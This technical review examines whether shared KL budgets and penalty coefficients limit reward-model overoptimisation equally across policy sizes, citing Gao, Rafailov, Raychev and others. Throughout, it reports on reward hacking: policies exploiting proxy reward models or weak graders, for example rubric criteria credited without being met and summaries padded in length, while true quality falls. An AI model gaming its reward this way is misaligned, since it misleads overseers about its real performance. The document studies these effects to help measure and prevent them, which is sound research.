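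These margins are small. For the 0.6B proxy, a statistical test did not distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, and ln M fitted slightly better once the researchers added realistic errors to the comparisons. For the two larger proxies, the tests favoured √(ln M) when the comparisons were error-free.

Aouad and colleagues report that their law is robust "across model sizes", meaning the sizes of the reward models. All the responses came from one policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The curves also show how reward grows with the amount of feedback, not with KL. The experiments therefore give no evidence on whether a small and a large policy have the same √KL slope.

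The researchers do give some evidence on the Gaussian assumption. For four prompts, they examined the gold rewards of all 8,192 responses. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones (skewness from −0.75 to −0.22, where a Gaussian has zero). Because exceptionally good responses are rarer than a Gaussian implies, a policy should gain somewhat less than the Gaussian formula predicts.

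### Where the line bends

Gao and colleagues also saw proxy rewards rise roughly in line with √KL, but only after a bend at low KL. They couldn't find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well. The best-of-n scores looked linear, but a straight line fitted them poorly, and the curves they tried underestimated the proxy reward at higher KLs. They fitted gold rewards more successfully, using different formulas. Their main experiments varied the reward model and kept the policy at 1.2B, whereas Bai and colleagues varied the policy.

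If the curve bends, its slope depends on where the lab measures it. If one model's run covers 0 to 5 nats and another's covers 5 to 50, their slopes may differ even if both follow the same curve. To compare the slopes fairly, the lab needs to measure both models over the same range of KL.

The upper tail of the rewards can matter more than the bend. Suppose S's rewards had the same standard deviation of 1.0 but followed an exponential distribution, in which high values are more common than in a Gaussian. The ideal policy would then gain 10.4 at 8 nats instead of 4.0. Mroueh covers such cases by adding a term proportional to KL itself:

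gain ≤ σ × √(2 KL) + c × KL

where c depends on how slowly the tail falls. Two models with the same σ can therefore have very different curves. This is hard to check in advance, because rewards can look Gaussian in a few hundred samples and still have a heavier tail further out. At 8 nats, the relevant responses may be ones that the base policy writes once in 32,000 attempts.

### Heavy tails

KL doesn't limit the average reward when the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a given reward falls more slowly than any exponential as that reward rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL from the base policy.

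With some reward distributions, a policy can raise its average reward substantially with little KL by very occasionally producing an enormous reward. Suppose the base policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t². A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a million responses. Raising that to once in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL of only 0.08 nats. Rewards above a million require even less KL. Their base chance is one in a trillion, and raising it to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL of about 0.00015 nats. With Gaussian rewards and a standard deviation of 1.0, a gain of 10 would take 50 nats.

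This is most worrying when the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into true quality and error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a policy can raise its proxy reward without limit while its true quality stays about where it started. If both are light-tailed and independent, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. They acknowledge that the two do not seem to be independent in practice.

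Their tests suggest that current reward models are safe from the extreme case. They scored random token sequences with a 1.4B reward model and chatbot responses with a 7B one, and both sets of rewards looked roughly Gaussian. The 7B model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences that the 7B model would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in reward but have a KL of 13.35 nats, because the chatbot would almost never write that sequence by itself.

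A model with a limited response length has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, but they can still behave that way over the range that matters. A lab can prevent this by capping the reward. The tests don't show whether one reward model's scores have the same tail for a small policy as for a large one, so they aren't enough to compare policies of different sizes.

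### Measurements of reward spread

The √KL slope depends on the reward spread, so it would help to measure the spread at several policy sizes, but there is little direct evidence of this kind. Bai and colleagues found roughly parallel lines across a 4,000-fold range of sizes. This is indirect evidence that the spread didn't change much, but only if ρ didn't change much either.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the spread depends on both the policy and the reward model. They prove that the same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, even when both policies start with the same average true reward. They also measured the variance of six reward models and of the true reward, all adjusted to a common scale, over the responses of a single 2.8B policy. The variance ranged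 from 0.111 to 0.630, which corresponds to spreads of 0.33 to 0.79. Changing only the reward function could therefore change the ideal slope by a factor of 2.4, more than the difference between S and L.

The variance also predicted the increase in proxy reward after one pass through the training data, with a correlation of 0.98. However, this correlation comes from only the six reward models, and the increase is measured per pass, not per nat of KL.

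Razin and colleagues also trained some reward models on comparisons between the policy's own responses and others on comparisons between responses from elsewhere. The variance was 0.630 with only the policy's own responses and 0.314 with none, so the spreads were 0.79 and 0.56. Labs often collect comparisons from their largest model, as Bai and colleagues did. If the same effect holds across sizes, a shared reward model trained on L's responses would separate L's responses better than S's, and the spreads would partly reflect where the training data came from.

 

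The spread can also change during training. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a study of small models trained with GRPO, the standard deviation of rewards within each batch fell from about 1.8 to 0.6 on school mathematics problems, as the models settled on correct solutions. On harder competition problems, it stayed high and erratic for models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters. A batch can mix several prompts, so these figures aren't a clean measure of σ. Still, a threefold fall suggests that the Gaussian formula doesn't apply, because an ideal policy with Gaussian rewards keeps the same spread throughout training. When the spread shrinks, each further unit of √KL brings less reward.

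For pass/fail rewards, either model size can have the larger spread, depending on how difficult the lab's prompts are. If a model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is 50%. On an easy problem that S solves half the time and L solves 95% of the time, the spread is 0.50 for S and 0.22 for L. On the hard problem, it is 0.001 for S and 0.0995 for L.

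## Testing whether true quality peaks at the same KL

The √KL slope describes the proxy reward, which can keep rising long after the responses have started to get worse. A lab that limits KL to protect true quality needs to know where that decline begins. The direct test is to train policies of several sizes against the same flawed reward model, score their responses with a more trusted gold reward, and find the KL at which each policy's gold reward peaks. If S and L both peak at 9 nats, a budget of 8 nats stops both just before the decline. If L instead peaks at 3 nats, the same budget still works for S but lets L go well past its peak.

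Gao and colleagues ran this test with two policy sizes, and their result is the best evidence that the peak doesn't depend on size. Later experiments cover more sizes, but they either change the reward model along with the policy or lack usable KL measurements.

### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. In each pair of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold reward model score as better, and they held out a tenth of these comparisons to check the proxies' accuracy. The main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the KL could grow freely.

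Write d for √KL, and measure gold reward from the base policy's average. Two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at very low KL, where it gives an infinite slope.

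Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at ln d = a/b − 1 for reinforcement learning. In both cases the KL at the peak depends only on the ratio of a to b, so two policies can gain very different amounts of reward and still peak at the same KL.

Suppose S follows the best-of-n formula with a = 1.2 and b = 0.2. Its gold reward peaks at 9 nats, with a gain of 1.8. L's reward spread is 0.6 times S's. If the smaller spread shrinks a and b in the same proportion, L also peaks at 9 nats, with a gain of 1.08. But if L's responses differ less in true quality while the reward model makes errors just as large on them, the smaller spread might shrink only a and leave b at 0.2. L would then peak at 3.2 nats with a gain of 0.65, and by 8 nats it would have lost a third of that gain.

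The formula from Aouad and colleagues resembles the case where both peaks coincide, because the reward spread scales the whole gain without changing the KL at which the gain levels off. Their experiments used only one policy, so they couldn't test this.

The formulas also imply that the peak is broad. The table gives the share of the peak gain that a policy keeps if it stops at some other KL.

| KL, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
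|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

A policy trained with reinforcement learning to twice the KL at which its gold score peaks loses only 8% of its best gain. This makes the peak hard to locate, because a little noise in the gold scores can shift it a long way. It also means that a modest difference between two models' peaks matters little in practice, at least for average quality.

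### Why the reward model matters

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses that are unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, because that holds in its training data, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones. Random noise in the reward model doesn't explain the decline. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, only more slowly. If the noise and the gold reward had equal variances, each extra unit of proxy reward would bring half a unit of gold reward.

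So the peak depends on how soon a policy's responses become unfamiliar to the reward model, whereas KL measures how far the policy has moved from its own base. Policies of different sizes can have the same KL but differ in how unfamiliar their responses are to the reward model. For example, the small policies that Bai and colleagues trained wrote responses that were unfamiliar to the reward models even at a KL of zero. Using the same reward model for every policy is the fairest test available, but it may still be more accurate on one policy's responses than on another's.

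Better reward models also push the peak outwards. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could hold a constant across reward models of all sizes, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Fresh feedback should have a similar effect. They consider a run split into k equal stages, each with a new reward model trained on new comparisons. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up, the gold gain becomes

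gold gain = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

The peak then moves to k times the original d, or k² times the original KL. Two stages would quadruple the KL at which quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues expect this to break down when the stages become too short, and they didn't test it. Still, a peak of 9 nats depends on the policy, the reward model and the training recipe, so a lab can't assume it applies to a run with a different reward model.

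### Policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B and a 6B policy against the same 12M proxy reward model. The gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which shows how much a policy has exploited the proxy's errors, was also almost the same for both. They saw similar results with a 3B proxy.

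The 6B policy also started with a higher gold reward than the other policy and gained less from training. It had a lower KL after the same number of training steps, so a lab that stopped both runs at the same step would have compared them at different points on the curve.

Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model faster and peak at a lower KL. They suggest one possible reason why it didn't, but they didn't test it. The ideal policy multiplies the base policy's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the reward. If a larger base policy is just a more accurate model of how people answer instructions, the same factor acts on a better starting point, and the larger size adds no pressure on the reward model.

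The result supports using one KL budget for both of these policies. Extending it to other sizes is much harder to justify, because two sizes aren't enough to tell a constant peak from one that shifts slowly with size. If the 6B policy's true peak was at a KL 20% lower than the 1.2B policy's, stopping at the 1.2B policy's peak would have lost the 6B policy less than 1% of its gain, and noise in the curves could easily obscure that difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared models from 1B to 405B. If the peak kept falling by 20% with every fivefold increase in size, the 405B model would peak at less than half the KL of the 1B model.

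In a forum post about the paper, Leo Gao calls the policy-size result "very preliminary evidence". The paper lists a more detailed study of policy size as future work. It also warns that the fitted curves may not hold for models capable of actively manipulating a reward model, which the GPT-3 models were not.

Two policies with equal KL and equal gold reward can still have different gaps between proxy and gold reward if they were trained with different KL penalties. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the proxy reward at a given KL rose but the gold reward stayed the same, so the gap widened. For gold reward, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The researchers saw signs that this finding is sensitive to training settings.

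### Best-of-n gives every size the same KL

Reinforcement learning complicates comparisons between model sizes by adding factors such as the learning rate and random seed. Best-of-n sampling avoids these because it doesn't train the policy. Its KL has a simple formula that depends only on n.

To derive it, rank the base policy's responses by reward, and let u be the share of them that score below a given response. For a random response from the base policy, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its probability density is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, against 1 for the base policy, and the log ratio for a response at rank u is

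ln n + (n − 1) × ln u

Over the selected responses, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, and 10 nats for n = 60,000. The derivation doesn't depend on the model, so S and L have the same KL at the same n, provided no two responses tie.

Best-of-n also removes the effect of the reward spread. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* points out that best-of-n gives the same result under any transformation of the reward that preserves its order. Multiplying all of S's rewards by ten would change what reinforcement learning does at a fixed β, but not which of 1,000 responses scores highest. If S and L then peaked at different values of n, the difference would have to come from their responses and how the reward model scores them.

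Gao and colleagues compared policy sizes with both methods, and the 6B policy's smaller gain was clearest with best-of-n. One of their examples, from the 1.2B policy and the 12M proxy, shows how selection goes wrong. The question is what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score is a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the selected response is about potholes, and its gold reward is slightly higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

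Best-of-n can't test the high KLs that reinforcement learning often reaches, because a KL of 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion responses per prompt. A peak found with best-of-n also doesn't predict where the peak will be with reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL for the same amount of optimisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, human judges rated the two methods' summaries about equally at the same average reward, but the policy trained with reinforcement learning had a higher KL from its base. A lab therefore has to use the same method for every model size it compares.

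### When a confident model repeats itself

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one of which has the higher reward. As n grows, best-of-n almost always selects the better one, and the true KL approaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n.

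The formula fails when the same response turns up repeatedly among the n samples. Let ε be the selected response's probability under the base policy. Beirami and colleagues show that, roughly, the formula is accurate when n × ε is much less than 1 and may be far too high when it is much more than 1. With Gemma 9B, an open model, the formula was already far from accurate at n = 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", because the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

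This could bias a comparison between model sizes. Suppose the best answer to a short question has a probability of 5% under a confident large model and 0.01% under a small one, and every other answer is very rare. At n = 1,000, the large model gives the best answer almost every time, so its true KL is ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 nats. The small model's true KL is 5.9 nats, which matches the formula. A lab that relied on the formula would report 5.9 nats for both. If gold reward peaked at n = 1,000 in both models, the lab would conclude that they peaked at the same KL, when the large model's peak was at about half the KL of the small model's.

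The error disappears for long responses. A typical response from L has a surprise of 150 nats, so it would almost never occur twice in billions of samples. For short answers, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimate that accounts for the selected response's base probability and never exceeds the formula's value. Gao and colleagues used the formula, and some of their prompts had answers as short as "A sponge". Their best-of-n results therefore compare the two policies at equal n, and only approximately at equal KL. The reinforcement learning runs don't have this problem, because their KL doesn't come from the formula.

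### Three Pythia models trained on fixed comparisons

The main evidence against a shared peak comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them further on 92,000 comparisons between summaries. Their gold measure of quality was how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained models' summaries to those in the dataset.

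Direct alignment algorithms use β times the log ratio between the policy and its base as an implicit reward, instead of training a separate reward model. They adjust the policy so that this reward is higher for the preferred response in each pair. Rafailov and colleagues tested three versions, which differ in how the loss depends on the gap in implicit reward between the two responses. The loss in DPO (direct preference optimization) keeps falling as the gap widens. In SLiC it stops falling once the gap reaches 1, and in IPO it is lowest when the gap is exactly 1. They tested each version with seven values of β and three model sizes, for a total of 63 combinations.

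All three algorithms overoptimised, with win rates rising and then falling as KL increased. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these curves, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well as their formula. When β was low enough to allow a high KL, the 6.9B models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

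At the same settings, the 1B model reached much higher KLs than the larger models, performed worse and started to degrade almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. Tabacof and Joglekar found the reverse order of KLs in their simulated negotiations, where the largest model moved furthest at a shared coefficient.

Rafailov and colleagues also looked at what the models had learned. They sampled summaries from each trained model and fitted a regression that predicts a summary's log ratio from its length alone:

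ln( policy(y) / base(y) ) = γ × length of y + error

Length explained much more of the variation in the 1B model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more at every size when the KL budget was small. The paper suggests that a model with limited capacity, or with little KL to use, relies on simple features such as length. If so, more of the 1B model's KL goes into changing the length of its summaries, and each nat improves their quality less.

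Part of this relation would appear even if a model had no preference about length, because log ratios add up over tokens, so longer summaries tend to have larger totals. That doesn't obviously explain why the relation was so much stronger at 1B, but it makes the regression only a rough measure of how much a model exploits length.

### Why the two results differ

The range of model sizes can't explain much of the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues compared 1.2B with 6B models, and Rafailov and colleagues compared 1B with 6.9B models.

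A more likely explanation is that direct alignment changes the reward model along with the policy. The implicit reward is a function of the policy's own probabilities, so the 1B and 6.9B policies in effect have reward models of their own size. Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models lead to earlier and worse overoptimisation when the policy stays the same size. The 1B Pythia model's poor performance could therefore come entirely from its weaker implicit reward. If so, the two results don't conflict, and only the GPT-3 experiment isolates the effect of policy size.

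Training on fixed data also differs from reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores new responses as the policy generates them. Direct alignment on a fixed dataset never scores new responses, and its objective may leave their probabilities almost unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons between the first and second. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that always gives the third response, which appears in neither comparison. Small models may drift towards responses outside the dataset more readily than large ones, but the experiments don't separate this from the effect of a weaker implicit reward.

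The experiments also used different judges. The gold reward model in the GPT-3 experiments had the same architecture as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlated reward models could make their synthetic setting unrealistic. GPT-4 Turbo, the other judge, may have penalised faults that a 6B reward model would miss. If small policies produce more of those faults, the choice of judge alone could create a size effect.

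The model family seems less important, because Pythia models don't always follow the same order. In Çağatan and Akgün's reinforcement learning runs, the 2.8B model overoptimised most severely. These results aren't conclusive either, because each setting had only one run, but they suggest that the 1B model's rapid decline depended on the training method.

### Peaks measured in training steps

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested a wider range of sizes in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters to write short stories. At each step the policy wrote two stories per prompt, a judge model chose the better one, and the policy learned from the choice through online DPO. Unlike the Pythia models, these policies of different sizes could share one judge, which rated their new responses throughout training.

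The gold judge was a 32B model trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted higher. It was right 79% of the time. Raychev and colleagues converted its choices into ratings using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. They rated each policy every 10 steps for about 460 steps.

They used two kinds of 4B judge. One wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and the other gave the verdict directly. With the reasoning judge, the larger policies peaked sooner:

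| Policy size | Step at which gold rating peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | near the end of the recorded run |
| 4B | about 320 |
| 8B | about 130 |

The decline after the peak could be steep. In one comparison, the 4B policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from the judge that trained it kept rising. On the Elo scale, a drop that large means the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's stories about 85% of the time.

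With the judge that answered directly, the larger policy didn't peak early. The 4B policy peaked at step 420 and the 8B policy at step 450, both close to the end of the run. Raychev and colleagues don't claim to know why greater size led to an early peak with the reasoning judge. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but each curve comes from a single run.

These results don't show whether the peaks fell at the same KL. Raychev and colleagues kept KL values from their runs, but they decline to treat them as raw measurements. Software had smoothed at least some of the values before saving them, some are negative, and the full history of the processing is lost.

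The 8B policy peaked at step 130 and the 4B policy at step 320, but they could still have peaked at the same KL if KL grew faster for the 8B policy. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no penalty. If that held here, the 8B policy would have needed about six times the 4B policy's KL at any given step (320/130, squared). A ratio that large is possible, since Tabacof and Joglekar's largest model finished with five and a half times the KL of their smallest. But in the GPT-3 experiments, KL grew more slowly for the larger policy. If the same was true of the Qwen3 policies, the 8B policy peaked at a much lower KL than the 4B policy, and a shared KL budget would have been too loose for it.

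The gold rating also misses some kinds of damage. When its gold rating peaked, the 4B policy trained with the direct 4B judge began 94% of its stories with the same line. A lab that set its KL budget at that peak would have accepted this loss of variety. The peak might also fall at a different KL under another judge. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it preferred the direct judge's policies in only 42 of 80 cases, although the gold judge had rated them clearly higher.

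### Other tests at several policy sizes

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found no such effect of size on exploitation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters to answer medical questions. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged to be met. Three stronger models then checked the same answers. The researchers counted the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint but that all three stronger models rejected.

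This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points over training at all three sizes. The 32B policy was no better or worse than the 7B one at getting undeserved credit. The 7B policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. These comparisons are by training step, as are Raychev and colleagues' peaks. They fit the GPT-3 result that size made little difference to how far a policy exploited its reward model, but they can't show that the three policies had the same KL.

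*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models exploit their rewards less when answering questions about images. The lowest exploitation rate was 11.9%, for a 32B model with an improved reward and clean data. With a reward based only on outcomes, the reward still pointed the wrong way at 32B. The comparison doesn't match the models on KL, so the larger models may have exploited the reward less because training changed them less.

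Some studies that use policies of several sizes can't isolate the effect of policy size, because other models change with it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a remedy for reward hacking on Pythia policies of 1B and 2.8B and Qwen2.5 policies of 1.5B and 3B, each with a proxy reward model of the same size. The gold judge also changes, from an 8B reward model for the smaller policy in each family to GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger one. If the gold reward peaked at different KLs in the 1B and 2.8B policies, the cause could be the policy, the proxy or the judge.

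## Whether one penalty coefficient constrains all sizes equally

Many labs don't set the KL at all. They choose a penalty coefficient, apply it to every model and accept whatever KL results. Suppose a lab trains S and L this way with β at 0.2. If rewards are Gaussian and training reaches the ideal policy, the KL is σ²/(2β²) and the gain in reward is σ²/β, which gives these results:

| | S | L |
|---|---|---|
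| Reward spread, σ | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| KL after training (nats) | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| Gain in reward | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Highest possible rate of a behaviour that started at one in a million | 92% | 37% |

The shared coefficient penalizes each nat of KL equally for both models. Each model stops moving away from its reference once another nat would add less than 0.2 to the reward. S ends at a higher KL because its responses differ more in reward, so each nat adds more reward than it does for the other model.

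Using the same β for both models makes sense if a lab expects each nat of KL to do the same harm in either model and wants the most reward for that harm. At β = 0.2, S and L together gain 6.8 in reward with a total KL of 17 nats. Splitting the 17 nats equally would give them 6.6. But a lab that wants to compare the two models usually needs them to have changed by the same amount, and at this β, S has nearly three times the KL of L.

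The lab would have to lower L's coefficient to 0.12 to bring its KL up to 12.5 nats. The ideal KL depends only on the ratio of σ to β, so equal KL requires a coefficient proportional to the reward spread, whatever the number of parameters. Which size moves furthest at a shared coefficient also varies among real models. It was the largest in Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiations and the smallest among Rafailov and colleagues' Pythia models.

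### Pass/fail rewards can reverse the order

With a pass/fail reward, the coefficient β can determine which model moves further. Suppose S and L earn a reward of 1 for solving the hard problem and 0 otherwise. The ideal policy multiplies each model's original odds of success by e^(1/β), which is 148 when β is 0.2 and about 485 million when β is 0.05.

| β | S: success rate | S: KL (nats) | L: success rate | L: KL (nats) |
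|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 99.6% | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 | 100% | 4.6 |

At a coefficient of 0.2, S hardly moves, because its chance of success starts at one in a million and is still tiny when multiplied by 148. At 0.05, both models solve the problem almost every time, and S has three times the KL because it started with a much lower chance of success. The coefficient therefore appears to restrain the small model more at 0.2 and less at 0.05, so a lab that ran only one of these settings would reach the opposite conclusion from a lab that ran only the other.

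These are ideal policies. In real training, S might never sample a correct answer, and then this problem would add nothing to its KL at any coefficient.

### The coefficient depends on the reward's scale

The coefficient β is an amount of reward per nat, so it means little without the scale of the reward. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The final stage of training gave 10 points for each answer that a program could verify as correct, so the coefficient of 0.05 for the 8B model is equivalent to 0.005 with a reward of 1 point. With Gaussian rewards, multiplying the reward by 10 without changing β would raise the ideal KL a hundredfold.

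Some labs rescale the reward before applying the KL penalty. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (*Llama 2*, 2023) whitened their reward model's scores (subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation), partly to balance them against the penalty. If a lab divided each model's rewards by their standard deviation across that model's responses to the same prompt, S and L would both reach a KL divergence of 12.5 nats at β = 0.2.

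Whitening works less well if the lab uses the standard deviation of all scores pooled across prompts. Suppose the average reward also varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for both models. The pooled standard deviations are then 1.41 for S and 1.17 for L, and the ideal KLs are 6.3 and 3.3 nats, so pooled whitening narrows the KL gap between the models but doesn't close it.

The effect of a given coefficient also depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt and applies the KL penalty as a separate term, so it rescales the reward but not the penalty. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that both *Llama 2* and *Tülu 3* used, usually subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that, because of this difference,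 coefficients for the two algorithms aren't directly comparable.

Under GRPO, the effective strength of the KL penalty can also change during a run. When L solves the hard problem 1% of the time, the standard deviation of its reward is about 0.1, so a coefficient of 0.2 subtracts the equivalent of 0.02 of the original reward per nat. Once L succeeds half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the same coefficient subtracts 0.1, five times as much.

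Even for a single model, the coefficient that produces a given KL depends on what the reward measures. To hold an 8B Llama model at a KL of 0.15, Hollinsworth and colleagues needed median coefficients between 0.09 and 0.20, depending on how many lies their lie detector caught.

### When the penalty has almost no effect

At Bai and colleagues' coefficient of 0.001, a KL below 100 nats reduces the reward by less than 0.1. A preference-score lead of 0.1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response only 52.5% of the time. With a reward spread of 1.0, the Gaussian formula would put the ideal KL at 500,000 nats, which is implausible for responses whose total base entropy is a few hundred nats. Something other than the penalty therefore limited how far those policies moved from the base model.

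Comparing the total penalty, β × KL, with the gain in reward gives a rough test of whether the penalty is limiting a policy. For an ideal policy with Gaussian rewards, the penalty is half the gain. In the example with β at 0.2, the penalty is 2.5 against a gain of 5.0 for S, and 0.9 against a gain of 1.8 for L. The share differs for other kinds of reward, but if the penalty is only 1% of the gain, something else probably stopped the policy from moving further from the reference model.

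The learning rate and the length of training are the obvious factors that could change the KL a model reaches at a given β. Touvron and colleagues trained every size for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Two models stopped early in this way can reach very different KLs with the same β and identical reward spreads, because one may learn faster.

### Coefficients in released models

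Developers who tune models of several sizes might have noticed if larger models needed a consistently higher or lower coefficient. The settings for three open model families are below. The third, OLMo 2, also comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which trained the 13B model in three stages.

| Model | Coefficient, β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | 0.000001 |
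| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.05 | 0.0000003 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.07 or 0.7 | 0.0000001 |
| Tülu 3, 405B | 0.05 | 0.0000001 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.05 | 0.0000004 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 0.1, then 0.03, then 0.1 | 0.0000003 |

The penalty coefficient doesn't change consistently with model size across these three model families. It falls as size increases in Llama 2, but rises and then falls in Tülu 3. In OLMo 2, the 13B model's coefficient is lower or higher than the 7B model's, depending on the training stage. The values can't be compared between families because the rewards are on different scales.

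Touvron and colleagues don't explain why they used a lower coefficient for the larger models. If they meant it to give the larger models the same KL as the smaller ones, that would imply that the larger models' reward spread was half as large. They could equally have meant to let the larger models move further from their starting points. Those starting points also differed for a reason unrelated to size. Before PPO, Touvron and colleagues had the 70B model generate many responses, kept the best and fine-tuned the smaller models on them.

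Lambert and colleagues based the 70B coefficient on earlier development runs at that size, but they report it inconsistently, as 0.07 in the notes to a table of settings and as 0.7 in the text. The table's notes also list 0.07 for an unrelated setting that the text gives as 0.1, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

The KL of the 70B run stayed well below 1 throughout, which surprised the researchers. They think the lower learning rate was probably responsible, because in earlier trials with a higher rate the KL could rise sharply at the start and average scores fell noticeably. The 70B model also had less left to learn, since before this stage it already solved 93.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 84.3% for the 8B model.

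Whether the penalty had any effect on the 70B model depends on which coefficient is correct. The model's accuracy on harder mathematics problems rose by 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points at 10 points per correct answer. If its KL was 0.1, the lower coefficient would give a total penalty of 0.007, a tenth of that gain. The higher coefficient would give 0.07, which would cancel the gain. This comparison is only illustrative, because the accuracy comes from test problems and the KL is an example value.

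The 405B run adds little to the comparison. Lambert and colleagues trained the model on one set of mathematics problems for only 75 steps, stopping when they ran out of computing time. They say that the computation needed for training limited how much they could tune its settings, so their using 0.05 for both the 8B and 405B models isn't evidence that the value suits both.

Their experiments with several coefficients are more informative about β's effect within one model. Lower coefficients led to higher KL, and higher KL usually meant lower average scores across a broad set of tests. On mathematics, allowing more KL didn't necessarily improve even the training reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* varied the coefficient for a 1B Pythia policy and found that a higher β kept the KL low but left the policy less room to explore. It argues that the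 penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction, because it treats all departures from the base policy alike.

### A weaker start at the same coefficient

Larger models are usually better at a task before reinforcement learning begins, so comparing sizes often also means comparing levels of skill. An experiment in *Tülu 3* varies skill while holding size fixed. Lambert and colleagues took two versions of one model, both the same size. One had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and the other had also been through a round of DPO, which made it better at the task. They trained both on school mathematics problems with coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1.

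Both versions reached the same reward in training, but at the same coefficient the weaker one ended with a higher KL. This is expected from the bound on success rates, since making a correct answer certain takes at least 0.69 nats if the base policy succeeds half the time and at least 0.22 nats if it succeeds 80% of the time.

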